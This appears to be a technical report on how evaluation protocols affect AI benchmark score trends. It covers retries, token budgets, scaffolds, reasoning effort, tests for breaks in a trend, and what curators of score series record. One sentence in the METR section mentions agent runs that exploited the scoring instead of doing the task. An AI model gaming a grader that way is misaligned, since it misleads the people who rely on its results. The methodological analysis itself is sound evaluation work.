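Most published evaluations that state a submission rule allow one submission per run. The study allowed many and counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. The gain from retries is the highest score reached later minus the score after the first submission.

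| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | +9.3 points | +25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 |

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose 0.3 points with a larger budget and 12.7 to 16 points with retries. These results are compatible because models reached 90% of the gain from retries within three or four submissions, well inside the 16 million tokens that published evaluations already allow. Allowing a second and third submission within the usual token budget would therefore raise scores far more than doubling the budget.

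Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain, and many of these were short attempts at the same question. The score with feedback is similar to pass@k because the model can keep guessing until an answer matches the benchmark's answer key. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason.

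Even the condition without feedback relies on the answer key, because the evaluator gives credit for the best submission, while a user would have to pick one without the key. The choice hardly matters on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct fix once they had found it, but on HealthBench they often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

HealthBench's gains from retries are probably inflated as well. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and on a sample where two stronger models agreed, about a third of its scores were off by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors were as often too high as too low, and the researchers argue that they cancel out on average. But an evaluator who keeps the best of several scores will tend to pick ones that are too high. HLE does not have this problem because the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

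The stopping rule for repeated answers also affected the results. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, it ended 92% to 100% of failed runs, and few ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model harder to try new approaches might produce further gains on these benchmarks.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens per task can use them on one run or split them into ten runs of one million each. Earlier comparisons of pass@1 with pass@k gave every run the same token budget, so pass@k could never be lower. When the total is fixed instead, pass@10 can be lower than pass@1 because each of the ten runs gets only a tenth of the tokens.

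The researchers calculated both from the same stored runs. On HealthBench, where scores are continuous, they counted an answer as solved if its score was above the median, so pass@1 is close to 50%.

| Benchmark | pass@1, one long run | pass@10, ten short runs | Gain | Correlation of gain with release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | −0.47 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | −0.47 |
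| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | −0.73 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | −0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | −0.33 |

Splitting a token budget across several runs works better than one long run when each short run is long enough to finish the task. On HLE, ten runs overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did not overtake one until the total reached between 23 and 30 million tokens, because each run needs a few million tokens to find and fix the bug.

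The last column is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the six models in pairs, 15 in all. The value of −0.73 on Terminal-Bench means that the newer model gained less from splitting in 13 of the 15 pairs, and the −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro means that it gained less in 10. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long one.

With only six models, a correlation at least as negative as Terminal-Bench's would turn up about 3% of the time even if release date had no bearing on the gain, and one at least as negative as SWE-Bench Pro's about 23% of the time. The correlation is negative on all five benchmarks, but they are not independent tests because they share the same six models. Part of the decline occurs because newer models solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for extra runs to solve. The decline is consistent with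 the small voting gains that Hariri and colleagues measured for recent reasoning models.

### What a fixed budget does to old and new models

Older models gain more than newer ones from splitting a fixed token budget across several attempts, so the gap between them is smaller at pass@10 than at pass@1. The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on how the evaluator divides the tokens, even when the models and total budget are the same.

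The size of the budget can have a similar effect. Suppose an older model scores 40% with one million tokens and 42% with 10 million, while a newer one scores 50% and 65%. The newer model leads by 10 points at the small budget and 23 at the large one. A fixed budget understates the newer model's lead when the gap grows with the budget like this, but has little effect on it when both models' scores rise by similar amounts.

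McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain more from extra tokens on some benchmarks. The rank correlation between release date and points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, measured after a model began to solve tasks, was 0.94 on the hacking exercises, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. The difference between generations was clearest on FrontierMath, where Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early and most later models were still improving, but that result rests on twelve tasks.

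Newer models also do well on small budgets. They usually start solving tasks after fewer tokens, and on four of six benchmarks they needed fewer tokens to solve a task they were capable of solving. The fitted number of tokens written per solved task fell by about 75% from the oldest model to the newest on the hacking exercises, and by about 19% on SWE-Bench Pro. Token savings were less consistent across benchmarks than the gains in solving harder tasks and in solving the same tasks in more runs.

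To track trends, the researchers recommend comparing models at a wide range of matched token budgets. Their absolute scores do not replace published ones, because they used subsets of the tasks and gave credit for retries. They also tested only one scaffold, and a benchmark that looks insensitive to token budget in that scaffold may be more sensitive in another.

### When more reasoning lowers a score

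In other experiments, more reasoning often left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

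The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out lower by chance, so the count is weak evidence of harm. It does show that a higher setting doesn't guarantee a higher score. The range of effort was also narrow. For the three Claude models, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, compared with none at the lower setting. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers could compare only "low" and "high", because OpenAI does not publish their token counts. Scores labeled "high effort" in a series may therefore reflect different token budgets for different models.

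*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) gives clearer evidence that longer reasoning can do harm, using tasks designed to elicit it. One task asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and surrounds the question with irrelevant probabilities or snippets of code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the numerical distractions, and to about 80% with the code, when it was asked to reason for longer. In its reasoning, it considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions.

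Models responded differently to the same change. OpenAI's o3 held steady on the numerical version and improved with more reasoning on the code version. In a second set-up, the researchers let models reason freely, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. Only there did DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fall, from 70% to 30%, as its answers to questions with five numerical distractions got longer. Length may not have caused the errors, since a model may write more when it is already confused. The researchers found no such losses on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. Their results show that longer reasoning can hurt on particular kinds of question, but not that it usually does.

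Measurements from 2026 mostly show that scores rise with effort on average, but not always at every step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports results for that model at different effort settings on two coding benchmarks, each run in three scaffolds. Token use rose with every step in effort. Pass@1 rose overall, but in most of the six combinations of benchmark and scaffold it levelled off or dipped at the middle settings. Accuracy rose smoothly on eight maths, science, general knowledge and code benchmarks run without an agent scaffold. In *RevengeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour, and it did better at high effort than at low effort in every game.

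A higher average can also hide individual losses. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), each of the eight models solved at least one Terminal-Bench task at its lowest effort setting but failed it at its highest. Each result comes from one run, though, and chance alone produces such losses. If a model solves a task nine times in ten at both settings, it will succeed at the lowest and fail at the highest in 9% of comparisons.

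### Scaffolds

An agent's scaffold decides which tools the model has, how the prompt describes them, what the model sees of its own history, and sometimes how many attempts it makes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes, Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. It found no other set-up choice with as large an effect, and says weaker models are the most sensitive.

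An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), lists scores for the same models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% in one scaffold and 70.2% in a custom one. GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-Agent and 33.2% in Agentless. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's own set-up, where some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and 57.6% in DeepSeek's run with Agentless. The two DeepSeek scores come from different organisations, so more than the scaffold may have differed.

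Brand and Denain note that some scaffolds generate several solutions and choose the best, so the result is a best-of-n score even if the chart shows it as one attempt. They recommend watching the single-attempt score, since it is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so choosing either as the standard favours one developer. A general-purpose scaffold is not neutral either. The specialised scaffold beat the general one in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller version of the bug-fixing test, and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing scientific papers.

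Even the software interface between the scaffold and the model can affect scores. Epoch AI cites a claim by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through the company's own interface than through the common one modelled on OpenAI's. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

Epoch AI describes two defensible ways to choose a scaffold. An evaluator who wants to compare models can run them all in one plain scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. Measuring the most that current systems can do requires the leading products, such as Claude Code, which are harder to reproduce. Tuning a scaffold separately for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark.

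Standard scaffolds also change. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its *SWE-bench Verified* scaffold in February 2026, according to its benchmark page. Scores from before and after the upgrade are comparable only for models that Epoch AI ran again.

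## How protocol changes create and hide trend breaks

In a score series, results from before and after an upgrade such as Epoch AI's new scaffold measure slightly different things. The effect on a chart depends on whether the new protocol raises or lowers scores, and on whether the protocol changes once or with every release.

The table uses six invented models, released six months apart, to illustrate the possible trend shapes. With one sampled answer per question, each model scores 0.5 log-odds higher than the one before, so the models improve by 1.0 log-odds a year. Majority voting adds 0.48 log-odds to each score. The columns differ only in evaluation protocol.

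| Month | One answer throughout | Vote from month 18 | Growing budget from month 18 | Vote in months 6 and 18 only | Vote until month 12 | Budget too small from month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 37% | 27% |
| 6 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 49% | 49% | 38% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 18 | 62% | 73% | 67% | 73% | 62% | 60% |
| 24 | 73% | 81% | 80% | 73% | 73% | 67% |
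| 30 | 82% | 88% | 89% | 82% | 82% | 71% |
| Log-odds per year after month 12 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

### One switch to a more generous protocol

Model A scores 59% with one answer per question and 70% with a vote over many answers, a difference of 0.48 log-odds. If models improve by 1.0 log-odds a year, the vote adds the equivalent of about half a year of progress without any change to the model. A series that changes from single answers to voting therefore jumps at the date of the switch but rises at the same rate before and after it.

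With voting used from month 18 onward, the invented series rises from 50% to 73% in six months, a gain of 0.98 log-odds. The new model accounts for 0.5 of that gain and voting for 0.48, so the chart shows about twice the real gain.

A forecaster who fits one straight line to all six scores mistakes the step for steady improvement and gets a slope of 1.25 log-odds a year instead of 1.0. The line reaches 95% about three months earlier than the models would if they kept improving at their real rate and evaluators kept voting. The error shrinks as the series gets longer. Measured from the first score to the last, a step of 0.48 adds 0.19 a year to the slope of a 2.5-year series, but only 0.05 a year to that of a 10-year series.

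### Budgets that grow with every release

If each new model gets a larger token budget than the one before, the protocol adds a little to every score and the line becomes steeper. Suppose a tenfold increase in budget adds g points to a model's score, and budgets grow by a factor of r each year. Then

extra slope = g × log₁₀ r points per year

McFadyen and colleagues note that the usual FrontierMath token budget has already risen from 100,000 to 1 million, and they measured an average gain of 11.7 points from raising it to 10 million. If evaluators raised their budgets fourfold a year over that range, the larger budgets alone would add about 7 points a year. This estimate is rough because it rests on twelve tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising budgets already at 16 million tokens would barely change the slope.

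On a chart, the line bends upward without a jump. In the table, the growing budget adds 0.2 log-odds at month 18, 0.4 at month 24 and 0.6 at month 30, which raises the slope from 1.0 to 1.4. This is harder to notice than a switch to voting because the protocol changes in small steps rather than on a single date. If budgets level off, the slope drops back to 1.0, and the chart shows a slowdown even though the models are improving as fast as before.

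Part of the extra slope can be real, because newer models often gain more than older ones from the same increase in budget. An evaluator can measure this difference by giving the older models the larger budget too. The older models' gain is the protocol effect, and only the newer models' additional gain reflects progress.

### Record series

In a record series, a strict protocol can't lower the line, but a generous one can raise it, and the higher score then stays.

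In the table, evaluators use voting in months 6 and 18 and single answers otherwise. Every score is a new record, but the series rises by about a year of progress in six months, barely moves for the next six, and then repeats the pattern. A reader might see two breakthroughs, each followed by a stall, although the models improved at a constant rate. After voting sets a record, models have to improve by 0.48 log-odds, or about half a year of progress, before a single-answer score can beat it.

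Repeated testing pushes a record series up in a similar way, because the series keeps the luckiest run. Lambert reported a standard deviation of 1.48 points for GPQA, which implies that the best of ten runs scores on average about 2.3 points above the model's mean. A model that many people test will therefore tend to hold a higher record than an equally good model that few people test.

Evaluators can also pick a lucky result by choosing the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested small open reasoning models with 16 seeds, keeping the seed fixed within each test. In some cases a smaller model with a favourable seed matched or beat a larger one.

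### A switch to a stricter protocol

Model B is a second invented model, released after Model A. On the same ten questions, its chance of a right answer is 0.95 on six, 0.6 on two and 0.1 on two. It gets an average of 7.1 questions right when it answers each question once, and 8 when the final answer is chosen by a vote among many answers.

| | One answer | Large vote | Protocol effect |
|---|---|---|---|
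| Model A | 59% | 70% | +11 points (0.48 log-odds) |
| Model B | 71% | 80% | +9 points (0.49 log-odds) |
| Model effect | +12 points (0.53 log-odds) | +10 points (0.54 log-odds) | |

If a series reports Model A by vote and Model B by single answer, the score rises from 70% to 71%. That is a gain of 0.05 log-odds, or less than three weeks of progress at 1.0 log-odds a year. The real gain, measured with either protocol applied to both models, is slightly more than half a year of progress. With the opposite switch, the score rises from 59% to 80%, a gain of 1.02 log-odds, nearly twice the real one.

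The line in the chart goes flat, then rises again at its old rate. In the table, evaluators who vote until month 12 and then stop get 62% twice in a row, between scores of 49% and 73%. A forecaster who saw only the first four scores might conclude that progress had stopped.

Evaluators often have good reasons to make a protocol stricter, such as correcting a mistake. Some public evaluation code for GPQA-Diamond always puts the right answer in option A. Sun and colleagues gave four models that version of the test, then changed the order of the options or the position of the right answer. Most of these changes moved the score by more than five points, and the models did best when the right answer came first. The largest of the four scored 67.4% with the right answer in that position. If a corrected test lowered that score by five points, the drop of 0.22 log-odds would cancel between two and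 three months of progress at 1.0 log-odds a year. The corrected scores would be better measurements, but progress would appear to stall on the chart.

### A budget that stays fixed

A trend can also be distorted when the protocol never changes, because a fixed token budget can understate the lead of newer models. An analysis by McFadyen and colleagues suggests why. It counts a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and a set of hacking exercises, the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Harder tasks may need more tokens, so a cap that was high enough for older models can cut off some of the newer models' successes.

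The line flattens gradually, as it would if progress were slowing or the benchmark were close to its ceiling. In the table's last column, the cap lowers the last three scores by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 log-odds.

Newer models' token savings work in the opposite direction. On HealthBench, every model levelled off early, so a fixed budget probably hides very little.

One way to check for this problem is to look at how the failed runs ended. In the runs with feedback, 39% of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, even with a budget of 10 million, compared with only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. If the share of failed runs that run out of tokens rises from one model to the next while the budget stays the same, the budget is probably hiding some progress.

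### What statistical break tests can show

Economists have long tested whether the trend in a series, such as productivity, changed at some date. The oldest of the common methods is the Chow test, from 1960. The analyst fits one straight line to all the scores, then two separate lines to the scores before and after a given date. The test asks whether the two lines fit so much better that chance is an unlikely explanation. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the statistic as

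F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before − SSR_after) / k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after) / (n − 2k)]

SSR is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their line, n is the number of scores, and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two for a level and a slope.

With few scores, the test can miss a real step, as the invented series with voting from month 18 shows. Real scores never lie exactly on a line, so suppose the month-6 model scores 0.1 log-odds above its trend and the month-24 model scores 0.1 below, a change of about two points each. The scores become 27%, 40%, 50%, 73%, 80% and 88%. SSR is 0.0719 for the single line and 0.0067 for each of the two separate lines, which gives an F of 4.4. With six scores, F has to exceed 19.0 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test misses a step worth half a year of progress, even when the analyst gives it the correct date. The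 threshold falls to about 4.5 with 12 scores and 3.6 with 20.

The Chow test also requires the analyst to choose the date before looking at the scores. Someone who spots the largest jump on a chart and then tests that date will find too many breaks. Analysts usually correct for this by calculating F for every possible date and comparing the largest value with a higher threshold. For a single coefficient, Zivot gives a threshold of 8.85, compared with 3.84 when the date is known.

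*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) warns that tests mislead when the proposed break date is too close to either end of the series, and recommends excluding the first and last 15% of dates from the search. In a series of 20 scores, this excludes the three most recent models. But people who follow AI benchmarks usually want to know whether the trend has just changed.

Bai and Perron developed the standard method for series with several breaks. It chooses the break dates that give the smallest total SSR when each segment has its own line. Trying every combination of dates would take too long for long series, but *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) provides an efficient algorithm. The analyst then tests no breaks against one, one against two, and so on, usually up to five. Each test adds a chance of a false alarm, so *Testing for multiple change-points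 in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) suggests a 1% significance level for each test to keep the overall risk at or below 5%.

They also recommend setting the thresholds with a bootstrap, even when published tables exist. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, multiplies each score's distance from the line by a random number with mean zero and variance one, and adds the results back to the line to create an artificial series with similar noise but no break. Computing the test statistic on 400 or 1,000 such series shows how large it gets by chance.

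The method has several weaknesses for score series. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that with more data, a break's relative position in the series can be estimated more precisely, but its exact date cannot. Some methods produce confidence intervals for the date that can be as long as the whole series. They also cite a finding that locating breaks one at a time, a shortcut that works for many series, fails when the series follows a linear trend. Score series in log-odds roughly follow such a trend.

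The standard theory also assumes that deviations from the trend fade, but if a new training method lifts one model above the trend and every later model uses it, the deviation is permanent. Estima, a maker of econometric software, notes that its Bai–Perron procedure cannot handle a slope that changes without a jump in level. Growing budgets produce this kind of break.

The tests miss many breaks even in series longer than the 10 to 30 scores that many benchmarks have. In *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, El-Shagi and Giesen (2010) simulated series of 100 observations with a break in the middle. The best tests without a known date found the break less than 40% of the time. Even a test given the date of the break would find it only about half the time, so much of the difficulty comes from the small size of the breaks they chose.

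*Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (Antoshin, Berg and Souto, 2008) reports that the actual error rates of the Bai–Perron tests differ substantially from their stated rates in small samples. It found that simulating new thresholds for each data set improved the results for most kinds of data in samples as small as 50.

The result of a test for a trend break can also change when data are revised or added. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* looks for a decline in Canada's productivity trend after 1990 and finds that the conclusions vary considerably from year to year, as statisticians revise old figures and add new ones. Benchmark score series have the same problem when evaluators re-run old models or when a few new models are released after a suspected break.

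A longer series would help to detect and date a break, but it would not reveal the cause. The six scores with voting from month 18 are the same scores that single answers would give if the model of month 18 had improved by 0.98 log-odds instead of 0.5. Any test that uses only scores and dates must therefore return the same result for both histories. Boldea and Hall caution that even when the analyst has a particular event in mind, a significant result at its date may come from a change at another date, and that usually many events could have caused the change.

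### Separating the model from the protocol

The most direct evidence of a protocol change's effect comes from running the same model under both protocols. Suppose a series contains only Model A's 70% by vote and Model B's 71% by single answer. Model A scores 59% by single answer, so the real gain is 12 points rather than 1. If the evaluator kept the answers from Model A's vote, the evaluator can rescore them without a new run.

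Scoring Model B by vote as well shows whether the protocol effect is the same for both models. Here it is nearly the same, at 0.48 and 0.49 log-odds. The effect differed greatly between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU, so measuring it on only one of them would not have been enough.

Sun and colleagues measured how much scores vary by chance before testing the effect of protocol changes. They ran four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, with 64 answers per question, then repeated the identical set-up. The averages differed by 0 to 1.4 points between the two runs. The team then changed one setting at a time. Using a different public version of the AIME questions moved scores by up to 3.9 points, mostly because the versions handle diagrams differently. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it moved scores by less than two points, as did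 splitting the model across more chips. Without the repeated run, an evaluator could not tell which of these shifts were larger than noise.

If the old model is no longer available, a second benchmark whose protocol did not change can serve as a control. Suppose the series that switched to voting rises by 0.98 log-odds at month 18, while a series that kept its protocol rises by 0.5 with the same new model. The difference of 0.48 estimates the protocol effect. This assumes that the model improved equally on both benchmarks, which may be wrong if, for example, its developer concentrated on maths and only one benchmark tests maths. Several controls from different fields make the estimate more reliable.

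The control also needs a budget large enough for the newer models. Otherwise, it may not show a real improvement, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute that improvement to the protocol change in the other series.

Analysing several series together can also help to date a break. Casini and Perron report that this substantially improves precision, and Boldea and Hall add that with enough parallel series the date itself can be estimated consistently. A control is still needed, because if developers switched to a new protocol on all their benchmarks at once, combining those benchmarks would date the switch more precisely but give no further evidence about how much the models improved.

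Some protocol changes arrive with the models that need them, which limits both approaches. An evaluator can't run a 2022 model at high effort if it has no effort setting, but can run the new model at its lowest effort, or with thinking mode off if the developer allows it, and compare that score with the old model's. The rest of the new model's gain comes from longer reasoning, which depends on both its training and its reasoning budget, so no run can cleanly divide that part between model and protocol.

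## Deciding what the series measures and what to record

No run can fully separate the model's effect on a score from the protocol's, so the curator of a score series (whoever collects and publishes the scores) has to decide what to hold constant. Four kinds of series are in use, each suited to a different question.

| Kind of series | Question it answers | What can raise the line besides better models |
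|---|---|---|
| Best result anyone can get | How high has any set-up scored by this date? | More people trying, bigger budgets, lucky runs |
| Fixed protocol | How do models compare under the same conditions? | Developers adapting models to that protocol |
| Fixed budget or cost | What does a given number of tokens or dollars buy? | Falling prices, if the budget is in dollars |
| Default result | What does a user who changes no settings get? | Developers raising the default effort |

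In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, treats a model's score as a function of what the evaluator spends on it in tokens, time or money. If the score levels off at low spending, METR considers the plain score fine to report. The choice between the four kinds matters most when the score keeps rising as spending increases.

### The case for and against each kind

The best result anyone can get suits people who need an upper estimate, such as a safety assessor asking what a determined attacker could do with a model, or a forecaster whose question resolves when any system passes a threshold. But that result depends on how much people have spent. According to figures quoted in METR's note, the accuracy of AlphaCode, a program-writing system, was close to 0% with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

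A curator can set a limit by raising the budget until the score stops improving and reporting the score at that plateau. METR did this for its time horizons, which estimate the length of task (measured by the time a human expert needs) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The method fails when the score is still improving at the largest budget the curator can test, as on the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises.

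A fixed protocol comes closest to isolating the model effect, so it suits anyone who wants to know how fast models are improving. But any protocol suits some models better than others. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA-Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A later model that follows the format will score higher even if it knows no more science, and the chart will show the difference as progress.

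A fixed budget keeps the curator's costs predictable and stops anyone from buying a higher score. It can also keep a test useful for longer. According to METR, the AI Security Institute capped one of its evaluations at 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeeded too often for the Institute to calculate time horizons. But a token budget can hide part of newer models' lead, as the previous section described.

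A budget in dollars has a different problem, because it buys more tokens whenever prices fall. Suppose a dollar buys 100,000 tokens this year and 500,000 next year, and a model's score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The series gains 5 × log₁₀ 5, or about 3.5 points, even if the model has not changed.

Curators can also fix the score and record what it costs to reach. METR's note describes the cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2 per success on average, provided the user can recognise a success. The measure captures savings that a score series misses, but it has no finite value for a model that never succeeds.

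The default result is closest to what most users experience, so it suits questions about the effects of AI on work. It is also the least stable, because a developer can change a default setting without releasing a new model. The word "default" may also apply to only some of the settings. For GPT-5.2, the benchmarking company Vals AI lists the temperature as "default" but the reasoning effort as "xhigh", which many users will not have selected.

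### Why two series are often better than one

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that models have to work out as they play. Its maintainer, the nonprofit ARC Prize, reports results from two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal, is the same for every developer's models, and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own features for handling long histories, such as preserving the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize says the two "answer different evaluation questions" and labels every score with its harness.

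The difference can be large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's September 2026 post on the model. Recording only one number would leave out either the like-for-like comparison or the higher result. Recording both as separate series also lets readers track the gap between them. If the gap widens from model to model, the plain scaffold is probably capturing less and less of what the models can do.

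Recording cost can also reveal progress that scores don't show. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on newly released maths contests. xAI's Grok 4 averaged 90.4% over four contests, at $7.56 per run of a contest, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast averaged 90.6% at $0.18. A chart of scores alone would show the two models as level, although Grok 4 cost 42 times as much to run.

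An extra series adds little expense when it uses the same runs. For example, a curator can track the cost of those runs, or compute both a voting score and a pass@1 score from the same stored answers. A second scaffold requires new runs, and a curator who can't afford both scaffolds for every model can run the second on a few leading models each year.

### How current curators choose

Six well-known series follow different rules. Epoch AI runs two, the Benchmarking Hub and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives their rules in *Included benchmarks*. The other four are ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, MathArena, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the series in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

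| Series | Settings for each model | Score reported | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Benchmarking Hub | Same prompt, developer's default temperature | Average of 8 or 16 runs on most maths and science tests | Fixed protocol |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Every effort setting and host with a score | Highest score on each benchmark | Best result for each model |
| ARC Prize, verified | Several effort levels; two scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 | One run at up to $10,000, shown with cost per task | Fixed protocol, plotted against cost |
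| MathArena | Settings the developer recommends | Average of four answers per problem | Fixed protocol |
| Artificial Analysis | Temperature 0, or 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another | Mostly pass@1, from one to five runs | Fixed protocol |
| METR | Scaffold chosen for each model | Time horizon from six runs per task | Best result, up to a plateau |

Several of these curators fix a rule for choosing a setting but let the setting vary. Epoch AI uses each developer's default temperature, and MathArena follows each developer's recommendations. This avoids running a model at a temperature its developer warns against, but it gives the developer control over part of the protocol.

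Artificial Analysis gives reasoning models the maximum output their developers allow, so its token cap can grow from one release to the next. This avoids penalizing models for long answers, but if newer models use the extra tokens, the growing budget bends the trend line upward.

Its other conditions are identical for all models within one version of the index, but the index went through nine versions in 2026, four of which started in September. Until June, for example, the coding tasks were the hard subset of Terminal-Bench, with a limit of 100 steps and one million input tokens. Artificial Analysis then switched to Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 250 steps and no token limit, and in September to Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a different scaffold. It publishes a dated history of these changes, so a reader can look up whether a jump in the index coincides with one.

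METR varies more of the protocol from model to model. Its staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then run the model on a separate, larger test set. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was sufficient and re-score runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. The series estimates what a model can do after a competent team has worked on its set-up, so part of any gain may come from METR getting better at that work.

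Curators also deal with chance differently. ARC Prize runs each test once. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects a model's results at different effort levels with a line, which helps readers notice an outlying point. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of a MathArena score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the model's accuracy and N is the total number of answers. GPT-5 scored 90.0% on the CMIMC contest after answering each of the 40 problems four times, so N is 160 and the standard error is 2.4 points.

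That formula treats all 160 answers as independent, although the four answers to each problem tend to be right or wrong together. The figure of 2.4 points is too low for predicting how GPT-5 would do on other contests of the same kind, where it could be as high as 4.7. It is too high for estimating how much the score would change if the team reran the same 40 problems.

### Taking the highest score

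The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number for each of 264 models. If a model has scores at several effort settings or from several hosting companies, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark to "capture the upper end of each model's capabilities". It groups scores this way only when they share a model name and release date, so a later update counts as a separate model.

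The rule makes sense when faults in the set-up cause the lower scores. A host that cuts answers off early can lower a score but can hardly raise it, so the highest score is probably the most accurate. Always using the highest effort setting would not solve this. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose scoring model treats each combination of model and thinking level separately, reports that stronger models at higher thinking budgets have more timeouts and cut-off answers. Those failures can make a model's average score lower than it is at a lower setting.

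When the scores differ only by chance, the rule keeps the luckiest one, as a record series does. If a model is equally good at every setting, then

expected excess = SE × m(n)

where SE is the standard error of each score and m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a standard error of 3 points.

| Settings tested | m(n) | Expected excess |
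|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 |

A constant excess would not affect the trend, but this one has grown because the number of settings per model has risen. If a series has one score for each early model and the best of four for each recent one, it rises by 3.1 points without any improvement in the models. At a score near 50%, that is about 0.12 log-odds, or six weeks of progress at 1.0 log-odds a year. Combining many benchmarks reduces random errors but does not remove this excess, which always raises scores.

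The real excess in the index is probably smaller. All settings face the same questions, so the standard error in the formula should include only variation between runs, not from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs would reduce the excess further. On GPQA, Lambert's figure of 1.48 points for the variation between runs implies an excess of 1.5 points for the best of four single runs, but 0.4 points if each score averages 16 runs. The excess could still be large on small tests that evaluators run only once. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, o3-mini's standard deviation of 5 points would make the best of four runs about 5 points too high.

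Reporting the highest score also creates less upward bias when the settings truly differ, because the better setting then usually scores highest. Suppose two settings each have a standard error of 3 points. The highest score is on average 0.6 points too high if their true scores differ by 3 points, and less than 0.2 points too high if they differ by 6.

A curator can keep reporting the best setting and remove most of the bias by splitting the runs. With 16 runs per setting, the curator can use the first eight runs of each to choose the best setting, then report the average of that setting's other eight as the score. METR uses a separate development set for a similar purpose when it chooses a scaffold. An outside curator who has only one published number per setting can't do this, but can record how many settings the highest score was chosen from.

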